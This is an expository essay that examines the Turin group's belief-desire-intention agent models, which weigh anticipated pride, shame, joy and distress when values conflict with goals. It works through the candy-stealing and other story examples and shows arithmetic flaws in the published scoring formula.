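# Shame and pride as guides to choice when values conflict with goals

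## Values, goals and emotions about oneself

An agent that holds moral values also has goals of its own, and sometimes it cannot achieve a goal without violating a value. It can settle such a conflict by predicting the pride or shame it would feel after each possible action and weighing those feelings along with the other expected consequences. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of choice in people. Between 2012 and 2015, a group of computer scientists at the University of Turin, working at times with a colleague in Lisbon, built it into artificial agents and described the rules in enough detail to work through by hand.

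In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo begin with the group's usual example, in which Max wants a chocolate candy and can get one only by stealing Mary's. If honesty matters more to him than chocolate, he goes without the candy; otherwise he steals it. They add that a strong enough desire may lead him to steal even if his sense of honesty is also strong. Later in the paper, Max can also ask Mary for the candy. She may say no, so asking is less likely to get him the candy than stealing, but it breaks no value, and Max will ask if he cares a great deal about honesty.

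A year later, Battaglino, Damiano and Dias (2014) added more characters to the story in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*. Boo and Charlie are both very hungry and want the candy that Mary plans to give to her friend Tom. Both value honesty, but Boo gives it a high priority and Charlie a very low one. Boo asks for the candy and becomes distressed when Mary refuses. Charlie steals it, enjoys it very much, and feels slightly ashamed. Mary is angry enough to yell at him.

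A choice like Boo's is hard because a candy and a principle are difficult to compare directly. The Turin group proposes that the agent instead compare the feelings it expects, including shame and pride. Eating the candy would bring joy and stealing it would bring shame, each with some intensity, and the agent can weigh one intensity against the other using a formula given later. It is not yet clear whether comparing feelings gains anything over simply ranking honesty above chocolate.

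### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Max, Boo and Charlie are all belief-desire-intention agents, a standard design that computer scientists took from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. An agent's beliefs are what it currently takes to be true, such as that Mary has a candy. Its desires, or goals, are states of the world it wants to bring about, such as having eaten the candy. To reach a goal, it looks for plans, which are sequences of actions with known or probable effects, such as stealing the candy and then eating it, or asking for the candy and then eating it. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed to pursuing through one particular plan.

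Commitment matters because an agent usually has more goals than it can pursue at once. In the 2013 version, every goal has three sets of conditions, for adoption, success and failure. The agent adopts a goal when the adoption condition is met, and drops it once it has what it wanted (success) or believes that it can no longer get it (failure). An adopted goal stays suspended until the agent picks a plan for it. The goal then becomes active, and the agent starts to carry out the plan, checking the world as it goes. If the plan fails but the failure condition is still false, the agent keeps the goal and can look for another way to reach it.

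The standard design treats theft like any other way of getting a candy. If stealing works more often than asking and takes no more effort, the agent steals. To change this, the Turin authors add values. A value is a principle the agent holds, such as honesty, with a number for its importance (its priority) and a list of violation conditions, which are the states of affairs in which the agent counts the value as broken. Taking Mary's candy meets one of honesty's violation conditions. These values belong to the individual character. Battaglino and colleagues contrast them with the social norms that other programmers had given to agents, such as not smoking in a bar. A whole group shares these norms, and they give an agent little guidance once it leaves the bar.

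Battaglino and colleagues (2013) prefer an explicit list of values to hard-wired good conduct because the agent can reason about the values and act differently in different circumstances. The list also gives the agent something to be ashamed about, which required a theory of emotion.

### Judging events and judging actions

The theory comes from psychology. Ortony, Clore and Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988, with a later second edition), explain emotions by appraisal, or how a person evaluates what is going on. After a World Cup final, one set of players is elated and the other devastated, although both have seen the same match, because each side interprets the result differently. Computer scientists usually call the theory OCC, after its authors' initials.

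According to the theory people appraise events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects against their tastes. Standards are criteria for judging conduct, often moral ones but not always. The Turin authors leave tastes aside and put the agent's values in the place of standards, which leaves them with six basic emotions:

| What the agent judges | Measured against | If the verdict is good | If the verdict is bad |
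|---|---|---|---|
| An event | Its goals | Joy | Distress |
| Its own action | Its values | Pride | Shame |
| Someone else's action | Its values | Admiration | Reproach |

One occurrence can fall under two rows. Charlie feels joy because his theft is an event that satisfies his goal, and shame because it is his own dishonest act. Mary feels reproach because the theft is someone else's dishonest act, and distress because it is an event that ruins her plan for Tom. The theory calls this combination anger.

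Earlier programs had used the same theory without fully separating values from goals. EM, an emotional agent from the early 1990s, had standards such as "do not cause my goals to fail", so it assigned blame only for lost goals. Another system, FLAME, learned which actions were good or bad from its user's reactions and had no values of its own. Battaglino and colleagues argue that an agent needs values independent of its goals, because otherwise it cannot be ashamed of an act that got it exactly what it wanted. Charlie's faint shame over his candy is an example of such shame.

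The theory suits programmers because it defines each emotion by a type of situation that a program can check for, not by bodily signs such as blushing or a racing heart. Ortony and colleagues insist that it is not a theory about emotion words. They prefer "a positive feeling about a desirable event" to "joy", and they describe shame as a negative feeling focused on one's own blameworthy action. When the 2013 agent "feels" shame, it stores a record with four entries: the type of emotion, its intensity as a number, the goal or value that gave rise to it, and the agent it is directed at.

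Ortony and colleagues describe what distinguishes one emotion from another but leave open the processes that generate emotions, which a programmer needs to specify. When Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer set out to put the theory into an agent specification language in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, they ran into unspecified details and implicit assumptions. Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, also say that appraisals are aspects of a situation that distinguish one emotion from another, not triggers that set emotions off. In the Turin agents, appraisals do act as triggers, since a rule outputs shame once the program has determined that the agent's own action broke a value. This departure is understandable because a program that has to produce emotions needs some way to generate them, but it means that the agents' behaviour is not evidence for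 or against the psychological theory.

The Turin authors count an action as blameworthy if its effects break one of the agent's values, whatever the motive, but as praiseworthy only if the agent does it to restore a value already at stake. Their example of pride is Max stopping a robber who has attacked an old lady.

Oddly, this means that Boo gets no pride from asking for the candy. Honesty was not under threat until somebody thought of stealing, so she has nothing to restore. Her honesty affects her choice only through the shame attached to stealing. Many people would say they were proud of having resisted a temptation, but the model does not account for that.

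### Shame, guilt and self-reproach

Psychologists group pride and shame together as self-conscious emotions. Tracy and Robins (2004), in *Putting the Self Into Self-Conscious Emotions*, argue that the usual models of basic emotions such as joy and sadness do not capture how self-conscious emotions work. The philosopher Gabriele Taylor, in *Pride, shame, and guilt* (1985), treats pride, shame and guilt as emotions of self-assessment. Each involves beliefs about oneself, and those beliefs differ for each emotion.

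Pride is approval of one's own action as praiseworthy. Shame is disapproval of oneself for a blameworthy action. Guilt is disapproval of something one has done and of its effect on others, and it need not lower one's opinion of oneself as a person. A university textbook chapter, *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, illustrates the difference with someone who has lied to a romantic partner. He feels shame if he concludes that he is a bad person, and guilt if he admits the lie but does not think it makes him a bad person. Embarrassment requires no wrongdoing and can come from something like tripping on the stairs in front of other students.

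Authors distinguish shame from guilt in different ways. According to the psychologist Michael Lewis, whose view Dan Zahavi reports in *Self, Consciousness, and Shame*, people feel shame only if they fail by some standard, feel responsible for the failure, and believe that it reflects a damaged self. Others distinguish the two emotions by whether the failure is public or private. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, consider the debate still open and propose that shame is about finding oneself inadequate, whereas guilt is about finding oneself harmful. On that view, Charlie could feel guilty without feeling ashamed if he thinks about Mary's loss and not about what sort of person takes other people's candy.

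The disagreement over what separates shame from guilt seems to matter less for measurement than for theory. In *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness*, participants filled in five existing questionnaires, each based on a different view of the distinction. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, put all the shame scales on one factor and all the guilt scales on another. So the questionnaires apparently measure the same two tendencies, even though their makers would disagree on how to define them.

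The Turin papers use "shame" and "self-reproach" interchangeably for a single quantity. The 2013 formulas have a term for "self-reproach", and the corresponding term in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing* is "shame". *A Character Model with Moral Emotions* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2014) uses both within a few pages, defining remorse once as distress plus shame and once as distress plus self-reproach. Guilt is not among the ten emotions that the 2013 agent can have.

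By the textbook's criterion, "shame" perhaps doesn't describe that quantity well, and "self-reproach" is arguably more accurate. The number comes from a particular act that broke a particular value. No part of the agent represents its opinion of itself as a whole, so the model has no counterpart to Lewis's damaged self. Some of what psychologists have found about human shame concerns this missing part, so those findings may not apply to the model.

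### Emotions predicted and emotions felt

The last distinction is between anticipated and immediate emotions. When Boo considers stealing, she can predict that she would be ashamed afterwards, and she can also feel a pang at the mere thought. The shame she predicts is an anticipated emotion, and the pang is an immediate one. In *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, Rick and Loewenstein (2008) credit this distinction to Loewenstein's earlier work, some of it with Jennifer Lerner. They illustrate it with Laura, an investor thinking of buying a share. She may imagine how disappointed she would be if the price fell, but when she chooses, that disappointment is only a thought about a future feeling. She may also feel afraid as she thinks about it, and that fear is immediate. Her mood may also be affected by a television programme playing in the background, which is an immediate emotion too,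 though it is unrelated to the share.

The literature uses the word "anticipatory" in two different ways. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reserves it for immediate reactions such as fear and dread, and calls predicted emotions "anticipated". The Turin papers use "anticipatory" for predicted emotions. They also describe the agent as something that "feels" these emotions while it deliberates, but the procedure they give for that stage only scores every plan and returns the best-scoring one. The rules that add pride or shame to the agent's emotional state run after it has acted.

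Anticipated emotions fit into the ordinary theory of rational choice. Rick and Loewenstein point out that an agent can maximise utility even when the utility of an outcome comes from a prediction of how she will feel about it. An agent like Boo is still weighing consequences, including her own later shame. Such predictions can be wrong. Subway passengers who imagined missing a train by one minute expected more regret than those who imagined missing it by five, but among passengers who had really missed one, the margin made no difference to their regret.

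Immediate emotions are harder to accommodate, because they can conflict with a person's own assessment of the consequences. Loewenstein and colleagues mention people who are terrified of a plane crash that they know is very unlikely. A craving for a chocolate within reach seems similar, and it may be what Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo had in mind when they wrote of Max being led astray by the prospect of pleasure. Their formulas have no separate term for craving, so a stronger craving can only be represented as a higher importance for the goal of eating. If Max then steals, he has picked the plan with the best score, so he has not been led astray.

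That would be a serious defect in a guide to right conduct, but Battaglino and colleagues in Turin were not trying to write one. They grant that one could program an agent always to choose the morally right action, but say they want to simulate practical reasoning about values rather than idealised moral deliberation. They name two uses for such agents, as virtual companions and counsellors, which must understand the emotions that go with moral choices to show empathy to people, and as characters in interactive stories. The work on story characters came early. *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2012) starts from drama, where a character's pride, shame and remorse help to convey moral values to the audience. To be believable, such a character has to care about its own goals as well as its values, and sometimes has to put the goals first. Charlie,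 who is hungry and does not care much about honesty, is therefore behaving as designed when he takes the candy.

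## How a threatened value leads to conflicting plans

Before Charlie can weigh stealing against asking, his program has to find both plans and work out how each would affect his goals and values. In the 2013 version, the agent first updates its beliefs from what it perceives. It then checks whether any of its values is at stake, adopts goals, looks for plans to reach them, and traces each plan's effects on its other goals and values. Finally, it scores the plans and picks one.

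### From perception to plans

In the model of Battaglino and colleagues, each value has a priority, violation conditions, and a number for how much the agent's society shares it. The priority and this number both run from −1 to 1, although their 2014 implementation uses a scale from 0 to 10. They do not explain what a negative priority would mean. A value is at stake if any of its violation conditions is true according to the agent's beliefs.

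A value can be at stake no matter who caused the violation. When the robber attacks the old lady, honesty is at stake for Max, although he has done nothing dishonest himself. Ceccaldi, Battaglino and colleagues add in *Modeling Emotion Understanding in Stories* that a value returns to balance when the violation condition stops being true, unless another condition on its list has become true in the meantime. If the robber drops the necklace and grabs the old lady's purse, honesty is still at stake.

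When a value is at stake, the agent has a reason to act, which the model represents as a moral goal. Every moral goal has the form "re-establish this value" and competes with the agent's private goals. The 2013 paper is not quite consistent about when moral goals arise. The agent adopts "zero or more" of them in the step where it forms its goals, but a later passage assumes that an agent who has noticed a value at stake must have a goal of restoring it.

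Private goals come from a set of inactive goals. Each has the conditions for adoption, success and failure described earlier, a record of its current state, and a set of plans that might achieve it. Max's goal of eating a vanilla ice cream stays inactive until its adoption condition, such as being hungry, is met. If the robber strikes at that moment, Max has two goals and needs plans for both.

The plans consist of actions written in an extended version of STRIPS, a classic planning notation that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes. The extension gives each change a probability, so a planner can calculate how likely the whole plan is to succeed. In this notation, the effects of the theft are that Max gets the candy and one of honesty's violation conditions becomes true.

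### What each plan would change

The look-ahead sorts a plan's effects into four sets: private goals it satisfies, private goals it threatens, values it restores, and values it puts at stake. The scoring formula later turns these into expected joy, distress, pride and shame, respectively.

Battaglino and Damiano encoded three short stories in this way for a study with human participants. In the first, Wallace's cousin wants the key to their uncle George's nursery so that he can take a rose for his girlfriend, and George does not want anyone to go in. In the second, a schoolboy called Tom (not Mary's friend) has lost his position as director of the school newspaper to Pier, who spread lies about him. Tom then finds evidence that Pier copied a class test. In the third, Mark has always wanted to be a judge in New York, and he gets the post just as his wife accepts her dream job in Rome. Set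 beside Max's two plans, their options look like this:

| Plan | Goals satisfied | Goals threatened | Values restored | Values put at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max steals the candy | Eating the candy | None | None | Honesty |
| Max asks for the candy | Eating the candy | None | None | None |
| Wallace hands over the key | None | None | None | Honesty |
| Wallace refuses | None | None | None | Loyalty to his cousin |
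| Tom humiliates Pier | Being director | None | Justice | Pity |
| Tom lets it go | None | None | None | None |
| Mark stays in New York | Being a judge | Being with his family | None | Family |
| Mark goes to Italy | Being with his family | Being a judge | None | Happiness |

Tom's second plan, doing nothing, is necessary because the agent chooses only among the plans it has.

If Mark had no values, he would still have a conflict between two goals, because no plan gets him both the judgeship and life with his family. Ordinary belief-desire-intention agents have the same problem whenever they cannot reach all their goals, and Battaglino and colleagues treat moral dilemmas as a special case of it. They add the possibility that a value obstructs a goal, as honesty does for Max. A plan to restore a value can also make the agent lose something it wants. If Max stops to deal with the robber, the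 ice cream van may be gone by the time he finishes.

Wallace has no private goal in the story. His conflict is between honesty and loyalty, and whatever he does threatens one of the two. Tom's conflict involves both values and a private goal, since revenge would restore justice and get him his position back but would go against pity.

In Mark's case, family is both something he wants and a principle he holds, so if he stays in New York, the program counts the loss twice, as distress and as shame. That may be right for a man who would miss his family and also feel that he had let them down. But a designer who enters the same concern as both a want and a principle gives it extra weight, perhaps without meaning to.

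In the 2012 version, planning can create new moral goals. Battaglino and Damiano illustrate this with Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis*, in which the Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy because there is no wind. Agamemnon's love of his country is at stake, so he has a moral goal of getting the fleet to sail. A seer tells him that the wind will return only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. When he forms a plan to do so, the look-ahead shows that her death would violate another of his values, preserving her life. He adds this value to those at stake, forms a second moral goal of protecting her, and makes a plan to save her. Each plan now restores the value that the other would sacrifice, and the 2012 version has a formal test for this pattern.

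The 2013 cycle has no such loop because the agent forms moral goals before it looks for plans, and only for values whose violation conditions are already true. If a plan would violate another value, the agent counts this against the plan during look-ahead but does not form a new goal to protect that value.

### Praise for motives, blame for effects

Battaglino and colleagues define praiseworthiness by an action's motive and blameworthiness by its effects. They cite Bratman's work on responsibility for the latter, because people hold an agent responsible for the unwanted side effects of its actions as well as the effects it intended. The look-ahead must therefore examine plans as well as goals. For example, wanting a candy is not wrong, but one of the ways of getting it is dishonest.

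An action can be both praiseworthy and blameworthy. If Tom humiliates Pier to see justice done, he deserves praise for restoring justice and blame for having no pity.

The procedure checks motives less strictly than the definition does. Suppose that Tom does not care whether justice is done and only wants to be director again. By the definition, he has nothing to be proud of. But the look-ahead still counts justice among the values his plan would restore, and the expected pride follows from that. The program seems to assume that an agent with a value at stake also has the goal of restoring it. It cannot represent an agent whose plan restores a value but who acts from another motive.

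The order of the steps also explains why Boo gets no pride from asking for the candy. The program checks her values before it looks for plans. The theft comes up only as one of those plans, after the check, so it doesn't give her a moral goal.

A thief, unlike Boo, can earn pride for honesty. Suppose that honesty counts as violated as long as Max has Mary's candy without her permission. If he steals the candy, regrets it and gives it back, he makes the violation condition false again and earns pride for restoring honesty. This difference is strange, even though Max also incurs shame for the theft.

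Shame has a similar gap. Tom's plan to let the matter go has no effects in the encoding, although it leaves an injustice in place. Shame requires the agent's own action to make a violation condition true, and here the condition was already true. Likewise, if Max walks past the robbery to buy his ice cream, he gives up the pride of helping but expects no shame for leaving the old lady to the robber. A designer could correct this by adding a condition such as "I ignored someone who needed help". But no added violation condition would give Boo her pride, because pride requires a true violation condition to become false.

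The 2012 version does reward restraint, at least in the example of Agamemnon. The agent monitors its expectations as well as the present state of the world, so Iphigenia's life is at stake as soon as Agamemnon has a plan to kill her. He then feels pride if he saves her, although in the model the threat comes from his own plan.

Returning to that rule would let Boo be proud of not stealing. But an agent could then become proud just by thinking of a crime and deciding against it, and the worse the crime, the prouder the agent would be. Most people would distinguish resisting a real temptation from merely thinking of a theft and dismissing it. To make that distinction, the program would need some measure of how tempted the agent was.

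Battaglino and Damiano came to see the missing pride as a gap in the model after participants in their 2014 study reported pride at preserving a value. They proposed that the model distinguish between restoring a value that is already at stake and preserving one that is only under threat. They left open how the agent would tell when a threat is serious enough to count.

### Writing the conditions by hand

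The Turin group emphasises that its rules for generating emotions do not depend on any particular story, and criticises earlier systems for lacking this generality. The rule that an agent feels shame when its own action puts a value at stake applies to sacrificing a daughter as well as to stealing a candy. But the rule works only if the program already has information about which actions violate which values, and that information is specific to each story. When Battaglino and colleagues implemented the candy story in 2014, they wrote the violation of honesty into the effects of the steal action. They also supplied the priorities of each character's values, as part of what they call "authoring data".

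The agent can therefore be ashamed only of breaking values that someone has written down for it. Wallace's story shows how easily a value can be left out. Battaglino and Damiano introduce it as a choice between loyalty to his cousin and loyalty to his uncle, but the values they give him are honesty and loyalty to his cousin. Uncle George matters only as someone Wallace should not deceive. If Wallace handed over the key and told his uncle, he might break neither value and expect no shame, even though George would still have lost a rose he did not want anyone to take.

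The candy story similarly gives its characters no value except honesty, so Charlie expects as much shame for robbing a starving child as for robbing one who has just eaten. To expect more shame for robbing the starving child, he would need another value, such as kindness, with a violation condition that depends on hunger.

A designer can also include too much in a value's violation conditions. Giving up his dreams is one of the violation conditions for Mark's happiness, so he expects to be ashamed of moving to Rome with his wife and baby. Many people would expect him to be disappointed instead.

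The program could instead learn the links between actions and values. FLAME learned from its user's reactions, but it had no explicit values to link the actions to. Battaglino and Damiano suggest an experiment in which people see what a character does and say which value it involves. Their answers could be used to check the designer's links or to learn new ones. The list would then depend less on one person's judgement, though it would still cover only the actions people had been asked about.

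### The cost of looking ahead

Even with a complete list of conditions, the agent has to compare the effects of every plan with every goal and value it holds. Battaglino and Damiano admitted in 2012 that this takes a lot of computation, but considered it essential for agents that deal with others. Battaglino's short summary of her doctoral project, *Agents with a Moral Dimension* (2013), repeats that detecting conflicts between plans takes a lot of computation.

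Comparing plans with each other takes more work than examining them singly, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of plans. An agent with three goals and four plans for each has 12 plans to examine but 66 pairs to compare. With eight plans for each goal, it has 24 plans and 276 pairs. The 2012 test for dilemmas compares pairs. The 2013 version only records the effects of each plan, and as Battaglino notes, the agent then no longer recognises a dilemma as such. She wanted to bring the test back, and the remedies she considered included attaching extra knowledge to the goals and calling outside procedures to work out specific facts while the planner runs.

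The later description by Ceccaldi and colleagues suggests another way to save work, although they do not present it as one. The agent first chooses one goal, according to how important and achievable its goals are, and then looks for plans and works out the emotions they would bring. It therefore examines far fewer plans than in 2013, when it scored the plans for all its goals together. The drawback is that values seem to come in only after the agent has chosen its goal. An agent that has already decided to get a candy can still prefer asking to stealing, but it is less clear how shame could make it pursue a different goal.

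The Turin group's 2013 remedy was to leave plans partly unfinished, a technique they took from the computer scientists Michael Brenner and Bernhard Nebel. Brenner and Nebel (2009) explain in *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments* that an agent usually knows little about its surroundings, and other agents keep changing them. Planning in advance for everything that might happen is much harder computationally than planning with complete information. Brenner and Nebel's agents therefore plan a little, act, look at what has happened and plan again.

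An agent can plan toward a goal before working out every step by using abstract actions, which stand in for the missing parts of the plan. "Get a candy" could be an abstract action. The agent cannot carry it out directly, but the designer guarantees that some sequence of ordinary actions will produce its effects if certain preconditions hold. The planner treats it like any other action and finds the actual sequence later, when the agent knows more.

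This has a disadvantage for an agent trying to foresee shame, which the Turin papers do not discuss. If the only listed effect of "get a candy" is that Max has a candy, the look-ahead finds no threat to honesty, and the plan seems as honest as asking for one. The designer could add a violation of honesty to the effects, but then Max would expect to be ashamed even if he ended up buying the candy. In the 2013 cycle, the agent chooses a plan, fills in the missing steps, and immediately begins to carry them out without scoring the plan again. If the first step it fills in is to take Mary's candy, Max will steal it before he weighs the shame.

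## How expected pride and shame enter a plan's score

When the look-ahead finds a threat to honesty, the agent has to decide how much the threat matters. For each of the four sets of effects from the look-ahead, it calculates the intensity of the joy, distress, pride or shame it expects. It then combines the four intensities into the plan's expected emotional reward.

### Four intensities with a common factor

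The calculation uses five quantities. Each goal has an importance, *I*. Each value has a priority, *r*, and a number, *d*, for how much the agent's society shares it. Each plan has a probability of success, *P*, and a number, *E*, for the effort it takes. According to Battaglino and Damiano (2014), the simplest way to set *E* is to count the plan's actions.

In 2013, Battaglino and colleagues defined the four intensities as follows:

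$$\text{joy}=\frac{P}{E}\sum_{\text{goals satisfied}} I \qquad\qquad \text{distress}=\frac{P}{E}\sum_{\text{goals threatened}} I$$

$$\text{pride}=\frac{P}{E}\sum_{\text{values restored}} (r+d) \qquad\qquad \text{shame}=\frac{P}{E}\sum_{\text{values put at stake}} (r+d)$$

The plan's score is joy plus pride, minus distress and shame. All four intensities contain the same fraction, *P*/*E*, so the score simplifies to

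$$\text{score}=\frac{P}{E}\times(\text{goals gained}+\text{values restored}-\text{goals lost}-\text{values violated}),$$

where each term in the brackets is a total of importances or priorities. The brackets contain everything the plan would change for better or worse. The fraction makes that net result larger or smaller, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

Battaglino and colleagues started from expected utility, the standard method of weighting an outcome's worth by its probability, and added the cost of effort. The 2012 version had weighed only pride and shame. Battaglino explains in her doctoral summary that the group added joy and distress when it gave its agents selfish goals as well as moral ones.

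The formula changed again in 2014, when Battaglino and colleagues dropped *d* in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*, so that pride and shame depend only on the agent's own priorities. The other paper of that year, on the character model, kept *d*. Both papers gave each goal two importances, one for achieving it and one for failing to. An agent might enjoy getting a candy but not mind much if it doesn't, while passing an exam might bring it little joy and failing a lot of distress.

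In Tom's story, Battaglino and Damiano give justice a priority of 8.5 and pity a priority of 7.5. They assume that his plans cannot fail and take one action each, so *P* and *E* are both 1. Leaving *d* aside, humiliating Pier brings 8.5 of pride and 7.5 of shame, for a score of +1, not counting any joy at being director again. Letting the matter go changes nothing and scores 0. Tom would therefore take revenge even if he had no interest in the job. If the two priorities were swapped, he would take revenge only if the job was worth more than 1 to him.

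When one act serves several goals, adding everything up in this way can make a larger theft score higher than a smaller one. Suppose Max gives honesty a priority of 7 and wants a candy, a comic and a toy car from Mary's schoolbag, each with an importance of 3. Stealing only the candy scores 3 − 7 = −4. Stealing the whole bag scores 9 − 7 = +2, because he achieves three goals and honesty counts once however much he takes. Yet most people would expect to be more ashamed of taking the bag.

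### The candy in numbers

This calculation uses the formula to compare stealing with asking in the usual example. The figures are hypothetical, on the 0 to 10 scale of the 2014 candy story, and the calculation leaves out *d*, as that version does. Eating the candy has an importance of 8. Stealing succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and asking with a probability of 0.5. Each plan takes two actions, getting the candy and eating it.

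| Priority of honesty | Plan | Expected joy | Expected shame | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Steal | 3.6 | 3.15 | 0.45 |
| 7 | Ask | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Steal | 3.6 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| 1 | Ask | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Max asks if honesty has a priority of 7 and steals if it has a priority of 1. To find out where he switches, write *G* for the importance of eating the candy and *H* for the priority of honesty. The cost is the same for both plans and cancels out, so Max steals when

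$$0.9\,(G-H) > 0.5\,G.$$

This simplifies to 0.4*G* > 0.9*H*, or *G* > 2.25*H*. He steals if the candy matters to him more than 2.25 times as much as honesty does. If the candy is worth 8, he steals when his priority for honesty is below about 3.6.

The figure of 2.25 depends on the odds, not on Max's character. It is 0.9 divided by the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. If Mary said yes eight times out of ten, the candy would have to matter nine times as much as honesty before Max stole it. If she said yes one time in ten, it would have to matter only slightly more than honesty. Two agents with identical goals and values can therefore behave differently because one has more generous friends. If asking works as well as stealing, Max won't steal however much he wants the candy, as long as he cares about honesty at all.

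Boo and Charlie differ in the other part of the rule, the priority of honesty. Battaglino and colleagues give Boo a high priority and Charlie a very low one. With these set to 7 and 1, the table above reproduces Boo's choice to ask and Charlie's choice to steal. The table also matches Charlie's feelings in the story, since the joy he expects from the theft is eight times as intense as the shame.

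Stealing has a positive score for Boo too, because the joy she expects from the candy slightly exceeds the shame. She asks instead only because asking scores even higher. If Mary were out of the room and stealing were the only plan available, stealing would be Boo's choice under the formula, even though honesty has a priority of 7 for her.

The figures also make Boo more honest than her designers intended. Battaglino and colleagues write that she won't steal unless she is very hungry. In *An Emotional Agent for Moral Impairment Rehabilitation in TBI Patients*, Ceccaldi, Damiano and colleagues (2020) say much the same of an agent to whom honesty is very important. They used the Turin model to study how people with traumatic brain injuries understand stories. But by the break-even rule, the candy would need an importance of 15.75 to make Boo steal, and the scale stops at 10. At this level of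 honesty, even if she is hungry enough to give the candy a 10, she steals only if the chance that Mary says yes is below 0.27.

The formula also omits the distress Boo feels in the story when Mary refuses. Her score for asking includes only the joy of success, because the formula counts distress when a plan threatens other goals but not when it might fail to reach its own. The importance of failure, which the 2014 papers added, could account for this distress. Suppose that going without the candy is as bad for Boo as having it is good, so that both importances are 8. Asking then brings as much expected distress as joy and scores 0. Stealing scores (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 7) / 2 = 0.05. Counting her distress at failure would therefore lead Boo to steal instead of ask, by a small margin, because stealing is less likely to leave her disappointed.

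In these calculations, the agent doesn't need to compare feelings in order to compare a candy with a principle. The expected joy is the importance of the candy multiplied by *P*/*E*, and the expected shame is the priority of honesty multiplied by the same fraction, so the program would make the same choice if it skipped the emotions and subtracted 7 from 8. The designer makes the candy and the principle comparable by putting both on one scale before the agent predicts any feelings. Such a scale, which a program can have without emotions, allows choices that a strict ranking would rule out. An agent that always put honesty above chocolate would never steal, however hungry it was.

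### Less shame for clumsy thieves

In the candy example, stealing usually works, and every plan leads to a net gain. The formula does much worse in other situations. The four problems below follow by simple arithmetic from the formulas published in the Turin papers, which do not discuss them.

The first concerns the chance of success. Because the formula multiplies shame by *P*, an agent expects to be less ashamed of a theft that is likely to fail. Suppose Mary is watching her candy, so Max has only a 0.3 chance of getting it. With honesty at 7, he expects 1.2 of joy and 1.05 of shame, and stealing scores +0.15. But trying to steal is dishonest even if the attempt fails. If Max counts the violation as certain, he expects 3.5 of shame, and the score falls to −2.3.

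The candy is worth 8 and honesty 7, so stealing has a positive score however small Max's chance of success. If he counted the shame as certain, the score would be positive only if his chance of success was above 7/8. Many people with some respect for honesty would hesitate to betray it for a slim chance of a candy, but the formula gives Max no reason to hesitate.

One could defend the formula by counting only a successful theft as a violation of honesty. If Max tried to take Mary's candy and failed, he would have violated nothing, so he would be right to discount the shame. The 2014 story seems to fit this reading, since its steal action both obtains the candy and puts honesty at stake. But then Max would have nothing to be ashamed of if Mary caught him with his hand in her bag. A designer who wanted him to be ashamed could make the attempt itself a violation, but the formula would still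 multiply the shame by 0.3.

The mistake can also go the other way, because some harms happen only when a plan goes wrong. Suppose Max wants to cycle through a crowd to catch the ice cream van. He has a 0.95 chance of getting there safely and a 0.05 chance of knocking somebody over. The ice cream is worth 8 to him, and not hurting people has a priority of 9. If the look-ahead lists the possible injury among the plan's effects, the formula multiplies both numbers by 0.95 and, with a cost of 1, gives −0.95. Weighting each effect by its own probability gives 7.6 − 0.45 = 7.15. The formula treats a small risk of an accident as if it were nearly certain, so an agent that used it would reject many ordinary plans.

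Pride has a related problem. Battaglino and colleagues hold that an action is praiseworthy because of its motive, so Max would deserve praise for trying to stop the robber even if the robber got away. Yet the formula reduces his expected pride in proportion to his chance of failure. The formula is at least consistent with the rule the agent applies after acting, which produces pride only if the value has returned to balance, but neither fits the definition of praise.

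### When every plan is a loss

If the bracketed part of the formula is negative, a higher chance of success (*P*) lowers the score and a higher cost (*E*) raises it.

Suppose an agent has two plans, each of which would achieve a goal worth 5 and violate a value worth 8, for a net result of −3. The first plan has a 0.9 chance of success and takes 1 unit of effort, so it scores −2.7. The second has a 0.3 chance of success and takes 3 units of effort, so it scores −0.3. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, even though it takes three times the effort and will probably fail.

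Preferring the lower chance of success makes some sense, because a plan that does harm only when it succeeds does less harm on average if it usually fails. In the 2012 version, which has a somewhat different formula, Agamemnon's score for sacrificing Iphigenia falls from −0.1 to −0.18 when the plan's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But an agent that commits to a plan because the plan will probably fail is no longer trying to achieve its goal, and it would be simpler for the agent not to act.

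The preference for plans with more actions when every option brings a loss is harder to excuse, and it affects situations that the Turin group cares about. Two of the three stories in the 2014 study by Battaglino and Damiano leave the main character only losses. Wallace gives honesty a priority of 7.0 and loyalty to his cousin a priority of 8.5. Handing over the key scores −7.0 and refusing scores −8.5, so he hands it over. This choice fits his priorities, but it depends on each plan taking a single action. If refusing took two actions, such as hiding the key and then saying no, its score would rise to −4.25, and Wallace would refuse.

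Mark's case is similar. According to the description of his story, being a judge is worth 8.5 to him and being with his family 8.0, while happiness has a priority of 8.5 and family 8.0. If losing a goal is as bad for him as achieving it is good, staying in New York scores 8.5 − 8.0 − 8.0 = −7.5, and moving to Italy scores 8.0 − 8.5 − 8.5 = −9.0. The study gives both plans a cost of 1, and Mark stays. But moving a household across the Atlantic surely takes more effort than staying at home. If moving had a cost of 2, it would score −9.0 / 2 = −4.5, and the higher cost would make Mark choose Italy.

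A planner that searched for the best score in such a situation could go on forever, because no plan is best. Wallace could always improve his score by walking another lap of the garden before handing over the key. A plan with ten actions would score −0.7, and one with a hundred would score −0.07. The 2014 study with human participants could not have revealed this problem, because every probability and cost in it was fixed at 1.

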